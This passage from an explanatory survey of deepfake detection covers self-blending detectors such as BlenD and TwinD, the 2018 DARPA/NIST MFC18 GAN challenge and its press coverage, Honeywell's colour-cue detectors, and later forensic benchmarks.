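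Celeb-DF++ adds many newer forgery methods to the one in Celeb-DF. Some of these animate a person's face from another video or a sound recording, and many don't paste in a face at all. The self-blending detector scored 0.734 on Celeb-DF++. The 24 detectors tested averaged 0.738, and the best scored 0.851.

### What current detectors detect

Yermakov and colleagues suspected that the leading detectors of 2025 had mostly learned to find blending, even though they were trained on actual deepfakes. They tested this in three ways.

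The researchers replaced the fakes in nine test sets with self-blended versions of the genuine videos. Two leading detectors still separated these from the originals with average AUCs above 0.97, though no neural network had generated any part of them. Adding self-blended pictures labeled "real" to a detector's FaceForensics++ training data lowered its average AUC on other datasets from 0.893 to 0.828, whereas adding them labeled "fake" raised it to 0.911. The researchers also brightened the face in genuine videos by 10% and pasted it back with a sharp edge. One leading detector distinguished these from untouched videos with an AUC above 0.96. With a soft edge, the brightness had to change by about 60% for the detector to do as well.

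The second experiment seems the most persuasive because detectors lost accuracy when they could no longer rely on blending. They kept some accuracy, so they must also use other cues. The brightness test suggests that this kind of detector may label a genuine video as fake because someone has retouched a face in it.

The team's own detector, BlenD, resembles the 2018 one. The team trained it on 25,000 genuine photographs, almost the same number as Li and Lyu used, and self-blended copies of them. It averaged 0.913 by video on 15 datasets, ahead of detectors trained on deepfakes, with 0.992 on UADFV and 0.900 on Celeb-DF. Better simulation explains only part of the improvement. The 2022 detector used the same kind of simulated fake but averaged 0.812 on the same datasets. BlenD also uses a large network that Meta had already trained on other images, and its photographs come from 50 varied sources.

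BlenD failed where there was no seam. On videos made with LivePortrait, which animates a face without an explicit step of pasting it back, its AUC was 0.550. This weakness matters more as generators increasingly produce the whole frame, and in November 2026 the same researchers addressed it with a second kind of simulated fake. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *TwinD*, trained a detector on "twins", which are fakes made from genuine frames:

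- A blob twin imitates a pasted face. The program changes the color of a copy of the frame, shrinks the copy to half size and enlarges it again, and blends the copy with the original inside a round patch. The shrinking and enlarging produce much the same loss of detail that Li and Lyu simulated.
- A reconstruction twin imitates a wholly generated frame. The program passes the frame through the autoencoder of a video generator, which leaves faint traces of its decoder, and then restores the original pixels in a random region.

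TwinD, which was also trained on the fakes in FaceForensics++, averaged 0.963 on 19 datasets, compared with 0.874 for the best earlier detector. On the five datasets in which every fake is entirely generated, TwinD scored 0.956, and no earlier detector scored above 0.781. Models trained only on twins, with no deepfakes, still averaged 0.943.

Neither kind of twin could replace the other. Leaving out the reconstruction twins lowered the AUC by 0.181 on wholly generated faces but hardly changed it on pasted faces. Training on reconstruction twins alone lowered the AUC on pasted faces by 0.330. Simulated training data therefore works well against unfamiliar generators only if researchers correctly guess what kind of trace those generators will leave.

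Random noise and reduced resolution lowered TwinD's accuracy more than that of earlier detectors, especially on wholly generated faces, probably because both hide the fine traces the decoder leaves. TwinD was still at least as accurate as the other detectors at every strength tested. It coped better with JPEG compression and blur, which the team had included in its training.

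## The 2018 contest and how the press reported it

Knight (2018) reported in *The US Military is Funding an Effort to Catch Deepfakes*, published in MIT Technology Review on 23 May, that leading digital forensics experts would gather that summer for a DARPA-funded contest. They would compete to produce the most convincing AI-generated video, images and audio, and would also try to develop tools that caught such fakes automatically. The article appeared a few weeks before the Albany group released its blinking preprint.

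Nobody seems to have published results from an event that fully fits this description. The closest match is the GAN challenge in MFC18, NIST's 2018 evaluation for MediFor. It was probably the event described, but that is an inference from dates, names and numbers.

### Matching the contest to NIST's challenge

The best evidence about the contest is a McClatchy report that Task & Purpose republished. McClatchy reported that DARPA would open a two-week contest in early July for about ten teams, including Lyu's group and teams from Dartmouth, Notre Dame and the research institute SRI International. Haiying Guan and Yooyoung Lee of NIST told McClatchy that the teams would have two to three weeks to process the data and return their output to NIST.

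NIST's own accounts of the evaluation, which Guan and Lee also helped write, are consistent with this story. *User Guide for NIST Media Forensic Challenge (MFC) Datasets* (Guan, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) dates the GAN images to April 2018 and the GAN videos to June, in time for a contest in July. Eleven teams entered for images, videos or both, which is close to McClatchy's ten. The main MFC18 tasks are a weaker match because NIST had scheduled final submissions for 2 May and scores for 16 May, a week before Knight's article.

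Knight's description differs from NIST's challenge in several ways. The challenge covered images and video but had no audio section. The teams ran their software on their own computers and sent in the output, so they did not need to gather. The fakes came from the contractor PAR Government and the University of Colorado Denver, not from the detector teams. Knight may have confused the two groups. DARPA may also have held a separate event, in which case its results remain unpublished.

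According to the registration form (NIST, 2017), anyone who would follow the rules could enter MFC18, but the deadline was 31 December 2017, only weeks after deepfakes had become widely known. The form dates from July 2017, before NIST's public plans mentioned GANs, so NIST may have set other terms for the GAN challenge. Guan and colleagues write that a small number of outsiders joined MediFor's own researchers in the yearly evaluations.

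The form also barred teams from publicly comparing their results with another team's until that team's results had come out elsewhere. This may be one reason no ranking appeared in 2018. NIST published one in November 2020, more than two years after the press coverage, and identified the teams only by code numbers.

### What the test contained

NIST built three test sets. The largest had 1,340 full images, of which 855 were manipulated. Another had 1,000 crops, small pieces of images that a GAN had either generated entirely or not touched. The third had 118 videos, 50 of them manipulated.

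In the contest, the word "GAN" covered more than just faces. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*, list local operations, such as filling a region with generated content or pasting in a generated object, and global ones that alter the whole picture. Some of the global operations were "anti-forensic", intended to disguise the traces a camera leaves. The videos included face swaps, dropped frames, erasures and inpainting, which fills a gap in the picture with plausible content. NIST's published results do not separate the face swaps from the rest, so they don't measure performance on deepfakes alone.

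The image set also mixed GAN operations with ordinary edits such as a change of color balance, which Lee and colleagues call a major drawback. Many of the fakes combined the two, and 126 of the 855 had no GAN operation. NIST had included ordinary edits to compare them with GAN operations, but it now advises readers to interpret the results with caution. A detector that detected only the color change could get credit for finding a GAN. The mixture could also penalize a good detector, since one that detected the GAN images perfectly and guessed on the 126 others would have had an AUC of only 0.93.

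### The results

Nine teams entered the image part. The best, known only as T24, had an AUC of 0.79 and caught 59% of the fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate. The runner-up, T25, had an AUC of 0.74 but caught only 17% at that rate. Two teams scored slightly below chance.

T24 also came first of the five teams that entered the video part:

| Team | AUC | Fakes caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| T24 | 0.74 | 58% |
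| T19 | 0.68 | 24% |
| T07 | 0.68 | 12% |
| T11 | 0.66 | 42% |
| T22 | 0.59 | 6% |

T11 ranked fourth by AUC but would have been the second most useful for screening, where false alarms have to stay low. T22 caught barely more than the 5% of fakes that random flagging would catch.

If an analyst used T24's software on 10,000 videos, of which 1% were fake, it would flag 58 of the 100 fakes and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 genuine videos. About one in ten of the 553 flagged videos would be fake, so a flag would be weak evidence against any particular video. The software would still save time. If a manual check takes ten minutes, checking only the flagged videos would take about 92 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for the whole collection.

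Even these figures are rough, because the video set was small. T24 detected 29 of 50 fakes, and a standard 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 71%. The false-alarm rate is even less reliable. Five percent of 68 genuine videos is 3.4, so the threshold depended on three or four videos. A detector that flags three of 68 could have a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 2% to about 12%. At 12%, the analyst would have nearly 1,200 false alarms to check.

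NIST also counted only each team's best submission, which favors teams that submitted many times. One team submitted 27 times for a different MFC18 image task. The published scores are therefore probably a little better than the same software would achieve on new material.

The MFC18 results give limited support to the press's portrayal of AI-made fakes as a new and harder problem. In the general video task, which covered manipulations of all kinds, the best of four teams had an AUC of just 0.59, so detecting manipulated video was evidently difficult with or without a GAN. For images, the best AUC was 0.83 in the general task and 0.79 in the GAN challenge, though the test sets differed too much for an exact comparison.

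The teams are anonymous, so it is impossible to tell how Lyu's group did. The group's reported AUC for its head-pose detector came from only part of the challenge's image set, so it is not comparable to T24's 0.79.

### Honeywell's overexposure detector

The entry rules let teams publish their own scores. McCloskey and Albright (2018) reported in *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues* how two detectors performed on the crops and the full images. The detectors came from Honeywell, an engineering company that also had a DARPA contract. The researchers had started from the design of a well-known face-generating GAN and asked how its output must differ from a photograph.

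Inside that generator, each pixel begins as a list of numbers. After most stages the software rescales the list by dividing each number a by the root mean square of the whole list:

b = a / √(mean of a² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The list (3, 4) becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13), and so does (30, 40). The generator therefore keeps discarding extreme values, and its final layer, which mixes the list into red, green and blue, seldom produces a completely white pixel. Cameras have no such restraint. A lamp or a bright sky often exceeds what the sensor can record, which leaves a patch of pure white.

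The overexposure detector measures how much of a picture is very bright. It calculates the share of pixels at or above 240, 245, 250 and 255 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Few bright pixels suggest that a GAN made the picture, and a simple classifier, trained on 1,387 GAN images and a set of ordinary photographs, turns the four shares into a score.

It had an AUC of 0.70 on the crops and 0.61 on the full images. McCloskey and Albright attribute the gap partly to measuring the whole picture. If a generated face covers 5% of it, the genuine 95% largely determines the result. Adding the share of very dark pixels, which should also be rarer in GAN images, unexpectedly lowered the AUC on the crops to 0.67.

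The other detector looked for unusual relationships between colors. A camera's red, green and blue filters respond most strongly to different wavelengths, while the generator's weights for the three colors overlapped heavily. McCloskey and Albright therefore expected the colors in GAN images to be more closely correlated. The detector's AUCs were 0.56 and 0.54, little better than guessing. They attribute this to a shortage of training data.

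An AUC of 0.61 would have tied for seventh place among the nine teams in the image part of the contest. An analyst can explain the overexposure detector's result in a sentence, which is an advantage over most neural networks. But a forger could probably defeat the detector just by brightening the picture until some pixels turned white, and a carefully exposed photograph might trigger a false alarm.

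### Could a GAN learn to pass every test?

David Gunning, who was running MediFor that spring, told Knight that a GAN given every known detection technique could in theory learn to pass them all, and that nobody knew whether there was a limit. The article's subheading, that DARPA's technologists "admit that it might be a losing battle", is gloomier than his remarks, which were about theory and left the question open.

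McCloskey and Albright describe how a forger might do it. The forger adds the detector to the GAN's discriminator and continues training, so that the generator now tries to reduce

ordinary GAN loss + λ × S(G(z)),

where G(z) is the generated image, S is the detector's suspicion score for it, and λ sets how much that score counts. With ten detectors there would be ten such terms. The method requires each detector to be differentiable, which means that software can calculate how a slight change in any pixel would change the score. The generator then learns which changes lower it. Detectors made from neural networks normally meet this condition. Honeywell's pixel count does not, because a pixel either reaches 240 or it doesn't, but a forger could substitute a smooth approximation.

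The argument is strong, but it relies on several assumptions. The forger must have a copy of each detector or something very similar. The generator's pictures must be able to pass all the detectors at once without becoming less convincing, and nobody had shown that this was always possible. The tests must also concern the picture itself, because retraining the generator can't remove an original video that an analyst finds online or change a weather record that contradicts the scene. Finally, the forger can train only against detectors that already exist. A fake stays the same once it is in circulation, so analysts can use the tools of 2020 to re-examine one that passed every test in 2018.

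FedScoop reported that Lyu had told MIT Technology Review about another, better method, which his group was keeping secret for the moment to preserve "a little advantage over the forgers". It may have been the warping or the head-pose detector, both of which the group published that November. While the method was secret, other researchers could not check it.

A forger who can run a detector but not train against it can still make several fakes and keep one that passes. If the detector catches 58% of fakes, the chance that at least one gets through is 66% with two independent attempts and 80% with three. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because fakes of the same person made with the same tool tend to share flaws.

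The main reply to Gunning is that these workarounds all take time, skill or computing power. Most deepfake makers in 2018 used a free tool and had never trained a network against a forensic detector, so even an imperfect detector could catch much of their work. It would do far less against an intelligence service, which could put in the extra effort and was closer to the adversary DARPA had in mind when it started the program.

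### The claim of "first" tools

Knight returned to the subject with a more hopeful article in MIT Technology Review on 7 August 2018. *US Dept of Defense Created Tool To Catch Deep Fakes* (JL, 2018) reprinted its opening, which credits MediFor with "the first forensics tools" for catching revenge porn and fake news made with AI. The article mentions missing or unnatural blinks, strange head movements and odd eye color as cues.

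Other outlets made the claim stronger as they repeated it. TechSpot wrote that the first tools had "rolled out". Sophos, a security company with a news site, wrote that the program was "claiming a victory" over deepfakes, although Knight's opening sentence had called the tools the "first". A reader could easily have concluded that the Pentagon had a finished product.

The detectors were research prototypes, and the published evidence at that point was much more limited. The blinking preprint had been out for two months but gave no overall detection result. NIST had only just run its video test, and the best entry missed about two in five fakes.

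Whether they were the first depends on what counts as a deepfake. In March 2018, researchers released FaceForensics, a collection of about half a million altered video frames for testing detectors. McCloskey and Albright list several other detectors from that year. Marra and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize GAN images, as did Hsu and colleagues. Güera and Delp used a network with a memory, somewhat like the one in the blink detector, to recognize deepfake videos. MediFor also funded a team at Purdue, where Delp worked, so the program had at least two groups working on such videos.

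In an excerpt published by the Social Science Research Council, Lyu's own group takes credit for "the first deepfake detection method based on the lack of realistic eye-blinking". This could mean the first deepfake detection method of any kind, or only the first to use blinking. The June preprint was certainly among the earliest for neural face swaps in video, but a claim to be first is hard to defend for AI-made images in general.

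### Later tests

NIST's plan for its next evaluation, *Media Forensics Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2018), has no separate GAN challenge, though Guan and colleagues say the 2019 data contained more GAN manipulations. NIST mixed them into a much larger general test, with about 16,000 images and 1,500 videos. It also offered "selective scoring", which measures a detector only on chosen types of manipulation. NIST set the submission deadline for 26 April 2019 and again accepted outside teams.

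OpenMFC, the public series that followed MediFor's evaluations, again included separate GAN tests. In its plans for the series, NIST (2020) asked for detectors that responded to GAN manipulations "specifically while not detecting other forms of manipulations". This requirement addresses the fault in the 2018 image set. NIST also gave entrants in 2020 and 2021 the GAN images and the 118 videos from 2018, without the answers.

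By then a much larger contest, the 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, had taken place outside DARPA. Lyu wrote in Scientific American that the top entry's average precision was 82.56%, and thought the winning methods were effective against deepfakes mass-produced by software, but urged caution in interpreting the results. Average precision is a different measure from AUC, so the figure does not show how much detectors had improved since T24.

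MediFor's successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), had a broader goal. In slides for prospective contractors, DARPA (2019) said it aimed to "detect, attribute, and characterize" falsified media, including combinations of text, images, audio and video. Attribution means working out where a fake came from, and characterization means judging whether its purpose is malicious. *DARPA Is Taking On the Deepfake Problem* (Corrigan, 2019) described the plan as giving computers enough common sense and logical reasoning to notice that something is wrong. In 2024, DARPA made some of the resulting tools public and opened a new series of challenges, according to *DARPA releases deepfake detection tools and starts collaborative challenges to develop more* (Chien, 2024).

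Test sets have been slow to include new kinds of generators. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (July 2025) presents a collection of more than 50,000 items from Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group Witness. Its developers found that the vast majority of existing benchmarks still mostly covered GAN images and deepfake videos. Many newer image generators instead use diffusion, which builds a picture by removing noise step by step. Another benchmark from the same year covered eight diffusion generators, but four of them were versions of Stable Diffusion.
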